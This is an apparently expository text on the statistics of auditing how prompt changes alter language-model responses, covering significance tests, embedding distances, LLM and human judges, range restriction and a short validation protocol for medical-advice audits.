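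We can't judge the system's other 3,275 descriptions from the 13 that were confirmed, because the researchers picked the 21 they tested partly for their good chance of passing. In the five cases that the paper discusses in detail, the model also estimated a gap between the collections that was 1.4 to 3 times as large as the crowdworkers' estimate. For example, it estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common in reviews of one airline than of another, while the crowdworkers' ratings gave a difference of 16 points. The model may have misjudged some texts, which would explain part of the discrepancy. But its estimates also came from the same half of the texts that the system had used to select the descriptions, and selection favours gaps that chance has exaggerated.

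The persona experiment is the most informative for perturbation tests because it shows that a description can predict which prompt produced a response without identifying what the prompt changed. Nearly 99 percent of the descriptions passed the statistical test, but only 65 percent matched the persona that the researchers had put in the prompt. The others usually named a related but less specific trait, and they still separated the two versions well, with an average area under the curve of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the matching descriptions.

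VibeCheck missed two of the differences that people found: GPT-3.5 may invent facts, and it keeps strictly to the question. Both concern what an answer contains rather than how it sounds, and an auditor of medical advice would care most about such differences. A list of traits about tone and formatting therefore doesn't show that the content stayed the same.

A single score can also hide what kind of difference a description captures. Kempf and colleagues separate a description's frequency f, the share of cases where it applies at all, from its accuracy, the share of those cases where it picks the right model. An earlier score combined them as

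f × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A description that applies to 10 percent of the cases and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every case and is right 55 percent of the time. The first could describe a rare but dangerous piece of advice and the second a faint difference in tone, so a tester should report both how often a description applies and how often it is right when it does.

### Testing the statin description

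Suppose a language model reads the 40 responses and proposes the difference "recommends a statin more often". Fisher's exact test is the natural way to check this. Of the 40 responses, 21 recommend a statin, 6 in one group of 20 and 15 in the other. The test calculates how often a random division into two groups of 20 would split those 21 at least this unevenly. The two-sided p-value is 0.010.

If the tester had planned to count statins from the start, this would be good evidence. But suppose the language model proposed 50 descriptions and this was the best of them. If none of the 50 described differences is real and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches a p-value of 0.010 can be as high as 40 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, as *You've Changed* (2025) does when it uses many text features to detect whether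 a model has changed. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, and the statin description is no longer significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues use, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false descriptions among those the tester accepts. The tester sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank i at which

pᵢ ≤ (i / 50) × 0.05

and accepts every description up to that rank. The statin description would pass if, for example, ten others had smaller p-values, because the threshold at rank 11 is 0.011. If it is the best of the 50, its threshold is again 0.001.

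Neither correction accounts for descriptions that the language model could have proposed but didn't. The model was given all 40 responses, so its descriptions reflect differences already visible in them. The tester should therefore test the descriptions on responses that weren't used to propose them. Holding back half of the existing responses would leave too few, since even 3 statin recommendations out of 10 against 8 out of 10 gives a p-value of 0.07. The tester should instead collect 20 new responses to each prompt. If only one description is tested on them and the counts are again 6 and 15, the p-value of 0.010 needs no correction. The new gap will often be smaller, for the same reason that the airline gap was.

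Pope and colleagues give a formula that helps with planning. With N new responses, half from each prompt, a description reaches significance in a one-sided test if its area under the curve is at least about

0.5 + z / √(3N)

where z is 1.64 for a level of 0.05 and 3.09 for 0.001. For 40 new responses, the required area is 0.65 for one description and 0.78 for the best of 50. Rates of 30 and 75 percent correspond to an area of 0.725, which is enough for the first and too little for the second.

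Someone also has to decide which responses recommend a statin. "Your doctor may want to discuss a statin" might or might not count as a recommendation. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that replacing true labels with a language model's labels can change the size of a measured difference or reverse it. The danger is greatest when the changed prompt also changes the style of the responses, because the labeller may then make more mistakes on one set than on the other.

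Even a confirmed result applies only to the patient in the prompt. The tester has to repeat the count with prompts about other patients before claiming that the perturbation makes the model recommend statins more often in general. Pope and colleagues keep all responses to the same prompt in the same half of the data for this reason, and they report how well each description works on other topics.

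### Whether the description accounts for the distance

Suppose the changed prompt begins with "Act as a comedian". The number of responses that recommend a statin rises from 6 to 15, and every response now opens with a joke. The description "recommends a statin more often" is true, and the distance between the embeddings is large, but the jokes may account for most of that distance. A report that gives the description alongside the distance would suggest that the additional statin recommendations explain the distance, which nobody has checked.

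A rough calculation shows how much the statins could contribute. Let a be the average embedding of the responses that recommend a statin and b the average of those that don't. If only the proportions changed, then

m − m′ = (0.30 − 0.75)(a − b)

and the cosine energy distance is 0.45² × ‖a − b‖², or about a fifth of ‖a − b‖². If ‖a − b‖² is 0.10, the statins account for a distance of 0.02. A measured distance of 0.14 above the noise floor must then come mostly from something else. As with the scores for individual words, the contributions of two changes need not add up exactly.

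To check directly, the tester can balance the feature across the two sets of responses and see whether the distance falls. The original prompt gave 6 responses that recommended a statin and 14 that didn't, and the changed prompt gave 15 and 5. Randomly keeping 6 that do and 5 that don't from each prompt leaves two sets of 11 that recommend statins equally often. The tester recalculates the distance between these sets, repeats this with many random selections and averages the results. The tester also has to recalculate the noise floor, because it is higher for 11 responses than for 20.

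Balancing this way discards almost half of the responses. The tester can instead keep all 40 and restrict the permutation test, shuffling the labels "original" and "changed" among the 21 statin responses and, separately, among the other 19. Every shuffle keeps the counts of 6 and 15, so the shuffled distances include the effect of the statins as well as chance. If the real distance is no larger than these, the statin description is enough to explain it. If it is clearly larger, something else changed too.

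The tester can also delete the statin recommendation from every response and compute new embeddings. Traces of it may remain, such as advice to have a blood test three months after starting treatment. Deleting any sentence changes the embedding, so the tester should compare the result with the effect of deleting another sentence of similar length. With sparse-autoencoder features, the tester can leave the responses unedited, drop the features about statins and recalculate the distance using the rest. Jiang and colleagues select features in a similar way to group mathematics solutions by style of reasoning instead of by topic. But information about statins may be spread over features with unrelated labels, and the result applies to the autoencoder's embedding, not to the one in the original test.

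A feature that passes these checks may still not be the underlying change. Suppose the changed prompt makes the responses longer, and longer responses mention more treatments of every kind. Balancing the responses on length would then remove the gap in statin mentions, but balancing them on statin mentions would leave most of the difference in length. In a similar example from Zhong and colleagues' 2023 work, women's accounts of happy moments mention family more often than men's do, but this could be because women's accounts mention people of all kinds more often. The balance check is therefore worth running in both directions whenever two descriptions are plausible.

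If much of the distance remains, the tester can look for further descriptions in what is left. Dunlap and colleagues routinely do this by training a simple classifier to identify the model from the traits found so far, then asking for new traits in the cases it gets wrong. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, the classifier identified the right model from the traits they found 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

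### When counting is enough

An auditor who only wants to know whether the changed prompt affects statin recommendations can count the responses that recommend statins and skip the embedding test. Counting shows the size of the change in terms that a doctor can assess, and it needs no assumption about embeddings. It is also more sensitive. With the figures above, the statins contribute only 0.02 to the energy distance, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise with 20 responses per prompt, while Fisher's test detects the gap. The same applies to length, tables and any other feature that the tester can name in advance and label reliably.

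The general test is useful for finding changes that nobody thought to list. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after ten edits to its stored facts, one of which involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model began mentioning Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, and it described entertainers as political figures. A standard set of yes-or-no questions showed almost no change.

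However, an embedding distance can also miss unexpected changes if they are rare. Kempf and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The description "gives harmful advice" distinguished it from the original model in only 3.4 percent of cases, though it was right every time it applied. If a perturbation changed 3.4 percent of the responses to one prompt in this way, the cosine energy distance would be about a thousandth of what it would be if all of them changed. A person or language model reading the responses is more likely to find such a change.

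Some changes do not show up in the responses. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that the user is a woman, and both of their methods missed this. They found that this was because few of the prompts gave the model an occasion to reveal the assumption. A tester would have to suspect the problem beforehand to choose prompts that do.

Direct counts also work well with the general test. The tester first counts the features that matter for the audit, such as the recommended drug and its dose, and then runs the permutation test, shuffling labels only among responses that match on those features. A low p-value suggests that the responses differ in some way beyond those features, and the tester can look for a description of just that difference.

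## Checking the distance against independent judgements of meaning

To find out whether larger distances go with larger changes in meaning, a tester needs judgements of meaning that do not come from the embedding. Usually, people or LLM judges rate pairs of texts without seeing the distances, and the tester then checks how closely the ratings follow the distances. A distance can agree with the ratings and still be of little use in a perturbation test, because if the pairs differ enough in topic, even a distance that detects only topic will agree with the raters.

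### Building a validation study

The pairs should resemble those in the real test, so in nearly all of them the two responses should come from the same prompt or from two versions of it. Random draws would give mostly typical distances, so the tester divides the observed range of distances into bands and draws the same number of pairs from each.

Raters should not know the distance, which prompt produced which response, or what the tester hopes to find. Hiding the prompt is not always possible, since a response full of jokes suggests that the prompt asked the model to act as a comedian. Raters should also judge meaning and form separately, as Qiu and colleagues' participants did. The question about meaning should fit the audit. For example, "Would a patient who followed these two answers get the same treatment?" is less ambiguous than "How similar are these answers?", and jokes in the answers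 need not affect the rater's judgement.

A rank correlation suits the results because only the order of the distances has to match the order of the ratings. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that a few outliers can inflate the Pearson correlation, and that noise in human ratings keeps even a perfect measure from reaching a correlation of 1. A correlation of 0.5 may therefore reflect a poor embedding or inconsistent raters, and readers need to know how closely the raters agreed to tell which.

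A correlation also does not show how often a cut-off gives the wrong answer. Suppose the tester counts any distance above 0.15 as a change in meaning. Raters find a change in 40 pairs, 30 of which are above the cut-off, and no change in 60 pairs, 12 of which are above it. The cut-off misses 25 percent of the real changes and raises a false alarm for 20 percent of the other pairs. If only 5 percent of pairs in actual use involve a change, about five in six of the pairs above the cut-off will be false alarms. Sampling equally from each band hides this problem, because it makes large distances more common in the sample than they are in practice.

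Rating pairs checks the embedding, but a perturbation test compares two whole collections. An accurate embedding can still go with a distance that misses a change, as ω did when a model went from an even split between surgery and radiation to always recommending surgery. The tester can check the complete procedure by calculating an energy distance from the ratings:

E = 2 × (average rated difference between the collections) − (average within the original) − (average within the changed)

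If raters give 0 to two identical recommendations and 4 to two opposite ones, E for the surgery example is 2 × 2 − 2 − 0 = 2, so the measure based on ratings detects the change. Each perturbation gives only one pair of values, E and the distance, so a useful correlation needs a few dozen perturbations.

### Two language models rate 200 pairs of discussions

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The models kept introducing new words, but the embeddings soon stopped moving far from where they began. The researchers concluded that the conversations had stopped producing new ideas. That conclusion relies on embedding distance reflecting meaning, so they tested whether it does.

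They took 15 conversations, three from each of five models, and cut them into 1,500 intervals of ten rounds. They embedded each interval with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and calculated the cosine distance for all 1,124,250 pairs. They then divided the distances into five bands with equal numbers of pairs and drew 40 pairs from each band, using no interval twice.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the 200 pairs independently. Neither received the distance, the band, the name of the model that produced the text, the text's place in the conversation or the hypothesis. They rated how similar the overall meaning was, from 1 (very different) to 5 (highly similar), with instructions not to rely on wording, style, layout or length. They separately rated how far the main topics overlapped, from 1 to 3, because two discussions of one topic can take different positions. The table gives rank correlations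 with 95 percent confidence intervals. The correlations are negative, as expected if similarity falls as distance rises.

| Judge | Distance and meaning | Distance and topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.861 (−0.893 to −0.820) | −0.751 (−0.814 to −0.673) |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.717 (−0.783 to −0.634) | −0.731 (−0.796 to −0.650) |
| Average of both | −0.856 (−0.890 to −0.811) | −0.765 (−0.824 to −0.694) |

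The judges gave the same meaning score to 68.0 percent of the pairs, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.782. Kong and colleagues also report a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.841. This statistic compares the judges' disagreements with those expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

Squaring makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point one, so κ can be high even when a third of the scores differ. For topic, the judges agreed exactly on 85.5 percent of the pairs, with a κ of 0.861. Each judge also rated 20 of the pairs again with the two texts in reverse order. For meaning, the κ between a judge's first and second scores was 0.937 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.913 for Claude. For topic, it was 0.857 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.926 for Claude.

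The design is careful, and the correlations are much higher than the 0.417 that Qiu and colleagues found between embedding similarity and human ratings of meaning. But Claude's ratings of topic correlated with the distance as strongly as its ratings of meaning, so topic may explain much of the result. Kong and colleagues do not report the correlation between distance and meaning among pairs with the same topic score. They also used no human raters and give no error rates for any cut-off.

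### Range restriction

A correlation depends on how varied the sample is as well as on how good the measure is. It tends to be lower in a less varied sample, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Kong and colleagues drew their pairs from all five models together. Each model supplied 300 intervals, so about 80 percent of the possible pairs join two different models, and fewer than 7 percent come from a single conversation, or about 13 pairs in a typical sample of 200. Yet the claim that a conversation stays near its starting point is about distances within one conversation, where the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.192 from the first ten.

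A varied sample can hide a distance's failure to track meaning among answers to the same prompt. As an extreme case, suppose a tester has 200 pairs of responses, half of them answers to different prompts and half answers to the same prompt. Raters give every different-prompt pair a 1 and spread the same-prompt pairs evenly over 2, 3, 4 and 5. The different-prompt pairs all have larger distances than the same-prompt pairs, but among the same-prompt pairs the distance is unrelated to the rating. The rank correlation over all 200 pairs is still −0.81, which the tester could publish as strong validation even though the distance is useless for comparing two answers to one prompt.

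Even a distance that works equally well everywhere looks worse in a narrow range. If ratings fall in a straight line as distance rises, with the same scatter throughout, the correlation in a narrower sample is

r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

where r is the strength of the correlation in the full sample and u is the narrower sample's standard deviation of distance divided by the full sample's. With r at 0.86 and u at 0.2, r′ is 0.32. The embedding has not become less accurate, but its errors are now large compared with the differences it has to detect. Perturbation tests work in a narrow range too, since responses to one prompt lie much closer together than random pairs do.

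The same effect applies to agreement between judges. If every disagreement in Kong and colleagues' data were by one point, the average squared difference would be 0.32, and a κ of 0.841 would imply that the average expected by chance is about 2. If both judges had instead given half the pairs a 4 and half a 5, the average expected by chance would be 0.5, and the same rate of disagreement would give a κ of only 0.36.

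Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries have met this problem with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) attributes high correlations with human judgement mainly to comparing systems of very different quality. Among systems with close scores, ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgement is near 0.

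*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, describes a similar problem with a hypothetical metric that estimates how easy each question is without using the answer. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the metric would correlate with quality, but it would give every system the same scores. A distance that depends only on the prompt's topic would have the same fault. The study notes that a weak correlation is more conclusive, because it can rule a metric out.

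The tester should therefore calculate the correlation for each prompt separately and average the results. Schaeffer and colleagues' figure of 73 percent for pairs that share an idea comes from comparisons within prompts. It is less impressive than a correlation of 0.86 but more relevant to a perturbation test.

### Triplets and forced choices

Judging which of two texts is closer to a third requires no rating scale. Umair and de Ruiter (2026) used this kind of triplet check in *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*, a study of when a listener could start to speak. Their method has a language model continue an unfinished sentence many times and measures how much the embeddings of the continuations vary. The continuations are only 5 to 10 tokens long, so the researchers used the check to test whether the embeddings still captured meaning.

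Each triplet contained a continuation, a paraphrase of similar length in different words, and a continuation with a different meaning. For "was a really tough experience", the paraphrase was "was incredibly challenging and difficult" and the third text was "from the main hallway suddenly". Umair and de Ruiter kept 78 triplets after automatic and manual checks. In 77 of them (98.7 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 96.2 to 100), the paraphrase's embedding was closer to the original's than the third text's was. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.861 for paraphrases and 0.654 for the texts with a different meaning.

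The check shows that this embedding does more than count shared words. But the third text always came from a different recording, so it differed in topic as well as meaning. An auditor would instead need a third text such as "was a really easy experience", which keeps most of the original's words but reverses its claim. Frias's embeddings usually placed such reversals closer to the original than a faithful restatement.

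People can also judge which of two pairs of texts is closer in meaning. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, studied how partners come to describe abstract shapes in similar ways. To choose an embedding, they showed 31 people two pairs of descriptions at a time and asked which pair was closer in meaning, or whether the two were equally close. The choices matched Ada (ada-002), the embedding behind most of Rauba and colleagues' results, in 83.6 percent of 1,447 comparisons. They matched SBERT, an older embedding, in 66.1 percent and a version of CLIP, which embeds both text and images, in 64.8 percent.

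The size of Ada's lead depends partly on the scoring. For all three embeddings, Ji and colleagues counted an answer of "equally similar" as a match if the embedding's two similarities differed by less than 0.1. Because Ada's similarities typically lie close together, Ada would get credit for nearly every such answer, while an embedding with more widely spread similarities would get credit for fewer.

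A second analysis, which needed no cut-off, measured how well each embedding predicted the human choices. Ada again came first, but its total log probability was only 5.1 higher than SBERT's. Averaged over the 1,447 comparisons, the probability Ada gave to the human choice was less than half a percent higher in relative terms. Most comparisons had only one vote, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed.

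Human agreement can be very low. In *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026), 115 people compared pairs of words or images. Seven text embeddings matched the choices about words 57 to 69 percent of the time, and text-embedding-3-large did best. When exactly two people saw the same comparison, they made the same choice only 52.8 percent of the time (κ = 0.056). That figure includes images, so it is not directly comparable, but it suggests that the embeddings could not have done much better. Li, Groos and Bent paired the words at random, so many of the questions probably had no good answer.

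Results also depend on the kind of text. Text-embedding-3-large did well on Kong and colleagues' long discussions. *SEFORA* (2026) reports that on teachers' comments about student essays, the model's correlation with human scores reached 0.67 only after the researchers put a sentence describing the task before each comment, and they still considered it too inaccurate for reliable evaluation. Two smaller embeddings stayed below 0.3, and BLEU stayed below 0.1. In Qiu and colleagues' data, however, BLEU had matched judgements of meaning at least as well as a whole-response embedding. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes the same inconsistency across many metrics and tasks. Testers therefore need a validation study on the kind of text they are auditing, such as medical advice.

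### What affects an LLM judge's score

An LLM judge is also a measuring instrument, and Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They changed one sentence in a Wikipedia excerpt and had each judge score the similarity of the original and altered excerpts from 0 to 100. The change was an inserted "not", a swap of "and" and "or", or a different name, place, language or date. The altered sentence had zero to nine sentences before it and zero to nine after it, taken either from the same article or from an unrelated one. The 3 kinds of change, 100 positions, 2 kinds of surroundings and 7 judges made 4,200 settings, each with at least 100 documents.

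Every judge penalised negation most, then changed names, then swapped conjunctions, but the size of the penalties varied widely. With the original surroundings, the average scores for negation and swapped conjunctions differed by 37 points for GPT-4o but by only 5 or 6 for the three GPT-5.6 models. For a single sentence and its negation, the average score ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

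Every judge gave longer documents higher scores, which is reasonable if the question is about overall similarity. A judge that scored only the share of unchanged sentences would give 94.7 to a 19-sentence document with one changed sentence. But an auditor may care only about that sentence. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one sentence negated, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 percent of the pairs at 90 or more, while GPT-4o scored 16 percent that high. A tester who treated scores of 90 or more as "same meaning" would get nearly opposite results from these two models, even though the same company made both.

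The position of the change mattered most for GPT-4o and Gemma 4, which scored a document up to 5.3 and 6.0 points lower on average, respectively, when the change was in the first half instead of the second. For the other judges, the difference was about a point at most. Showing the two texts in reverse order, as Kong and colleagues did, would not reveal this effect, because the change stays in the same part of the document.

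Surrounding the changed sentence with unrelated text raised the similarity score in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and change, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that this is because a changed sentence can contradict its neighbours when they share its topic. For example, a denial that O'Hare is busier than Midway fits badly in an article that describes O'Hare as an airline hub, but contradicts nothing in an article about a film. In a perturbation test, a reversed recommendation might therefore receive a lower score if the rest of the response explains the treatment than if it moves to other subjects.

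The judge's scores also depend on its instructions. With a scoring guide that gave credit for shared topics, Gemma 4 gave negated pairs an average score of 81. Removing the guide's descriptions of the score ranges raised the average to 91, and using a guide that reserved the top scores for equivalent texts lowered it to 64.

A fourth set of instructions had Gemma 4 convert each document into short statements of subject, relation and object, which a program then compared. Identical documents scored only 58 on average because the model extracted different statements each time, so the method is less objective than it looks. An altered pair outscored an identical pair of the same length 37 to 41 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean the alteration had no effect. Aksoy and colleagues found this by giving the judge identical documents, an easy check for any judge.

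The experiment measures how scores respond to a change, not whether the scores are correct. Because the negations always inserted "not", the judges may have reacted to the word itself rather than to the change in meaning. A tester could check this by adding "not" while keeping the meaning the same, such as by rewriting "start the tablets today" as "do not wait to start the tablets".

### When the judge and the embedding share an error

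GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of Kong and colleagues' judges, and their intervals covered ten rounds of conversation among three models. If one model's claim were reversed in an interval, Sol would probably still give the two versions a high score. The embedding of such a long text would probably barely change either, so the judge and the embedding would agree even though neither detected the reversal.

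A simple model shows why a correlation cannot detect this. Let the embedding's similarity be M + B + e and the judge's score be M + B + e′. M is the similarity in meaning, B is an influence they share, such as topic, and e and e′ are separate errors of equal variance. If these parts are independent of one another, the correlation is

(var M + var B) / (var M + var B + var e)

With variances of 1 for M, 3 for B and 1 for e, the correlation is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the variances of M and B are instead 0 and 4, in which case neither measure contains any information about meaning.

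An embedding and a judge are likely to share errors when the texts are long, when the judge's instructions give credit for a common topic, or when the developers trained the embedding on text or labels from a similar language model. In Kong and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings correlated more strongly with OpenAI's embedding (0.861) than with Claude's ratings (0.782). OpenAI also makes Sol, so the two may share some errors. Sol may also have been a more accurate judge than Claude, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

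Judge scores and embedding distances can differ more clearly on shorter texts. Aksoy and colleagues' judges gave low similarity scores to a lone sentence and its negation, whereas embeddings often place such pairs close together. A tester can therefore extract the main recommendation from each response and have the judge compare only those. Human raters can also help, but they may miss some changes. Aksoy and colleagues cite research on semantic illusions, in which readers overlook an altered meaning that fits the surrounding text. Testers can avoid this problem by planting changes themselves, because they then know the right answer in advance.

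### Whether the distance predicts anything else

Another way to test a measure is to see whether it predicts a separate outcome that it should predict, which psychologists call predictive validity. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether models whose responses differ more in meaning share fewer mistakes. This matters to anyone who uses several models to check one another.

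One study collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used three embeddings to calculate the average distance between each of the 703 pairs of models. The three resulting rankings of the pairs had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. They agreed this closely even though one embedding, MiniLM, cuts off long responses and the other two covered almost every response in full. The agreement therefore shows little about whether an embedding registers a change near the end of a long answer.

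Tieman and Markou then measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks and corrected for chance. The table gives the average correlation between semantic distance and these shared errors. A negative value means that models further apart share fewer errors. All three analyses account for the models' accuracy.

| Embedding | Distance alone | Distance, with compression measure held constant | Distance alone, after removing each model's typical level |
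|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | −0.019 (−0.108 to 0.070) | 0.160 (0.074 to 0.246) | −0.205 (−0.326 to −0.085) |
| text-embedding-3-small | −0.093 (−0.169 to −0.017) | 0.054 (0.007 to 0.102) | −0.166 (−0.270 to −0.063) |
| Qwen3 | −0.106 (−0.193 to −0.019) | 0.024 (−0.056 to 0.104) | −0.224 (−0.359 to −0.088) |

In the first analysis, MiniLM's distances did not predict shared errors, and the other two embeddings' distances predicted them only weakly. The second analysis held constant a measure based on how well a compression program can shorten two responses together, adjusted for their length and mix of characters. With that measure held constant, greater semantic distance did not predict fewer shared errors for any of the three embeddings. The compression measure, which does not take meaning into account, still predicted fewer shared errors when each embedding's semantic distance was held constant,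 with correlations of −0.216, −0.128 and −0.106.

The third analysis is more favourable to the embeddings. It removes each model's typical distance from the others and its typical rate of shared errors, then tests whether two models that are unusually far apart also share unusually few errors. Greater distance then predicted fewer shared errors for all three embeddings. The paper's summary is that semantic distance predicts no reduction once the compression measure is held constant. That fits the second analysis, but not every version of it, because a small negative correlation remained when the compression measure was adjusted in the same way as in the third analysis.

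Three embeddings ranked the pairs almost identically, but this agreement does not show whether their distances predict shared mistakes. If the distances failed to predict shared mistakes, that would not prove that the embeddings ignore meaning, because two models can write very different metaphors and still make the same error in algebra. An auditor of medical advice should choose an outcome more closely tied to what the responses mean, such as whether a doctor who has not seen the distances would treat the patient differently after reading the second set of responses.

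### A short protocol

The following steps would give a tester a reasonable check without a large budget:

1. Define a change in meaning for the audit, and fix the cut-off for the distance before collecting ratings.
2. Draw about 200 pairs of responses from at least five prompts, with equal numbers from each band of distance within a prompt. Include pairs from the same version of a prompt as well as pairs from different versions.
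3. Add negative controls. Give the judge identical responses, which should score at or near the maximum, and paraphrases with the same advice. Run the perturbation test on repeated pairs of batches from an unchanged prompt, where about 5 percent should be significant at the 0.05 level.
4. Plant changes of meaning in at least 60 responses. Reverse a recommendation, alter a dose or swap two drugs, and vary the position of the change. Match each one with a harmless edit of similar size, sometimes including a harmless "not". Even if the judge misses none of 60 changes, its true miss rate could be as high as 5 percent.
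5. Have two LLM judges from different companies rate meaning and form separately, with the distances hidden and the order of the texts randomised. Have people rate a random subset that includes pairs on which the judges agree, since shared errors can only be found there.
6. Report the rank correlation within each prompt, the agreement between raters, and the rates of missed changes and false alarms at the cut-off. Weight the bands by how common they are in actual use.
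7. Repeat the analysis with a second embedding from another developer. If the results differ, report both. If they match, the planted changes still decide whether the distance detects what the audit needs.
8. If planted reversals produce smaller distances than harmless paraphrases, do not describe a significant result as a change in meaning. Count the recommendations directly instead.
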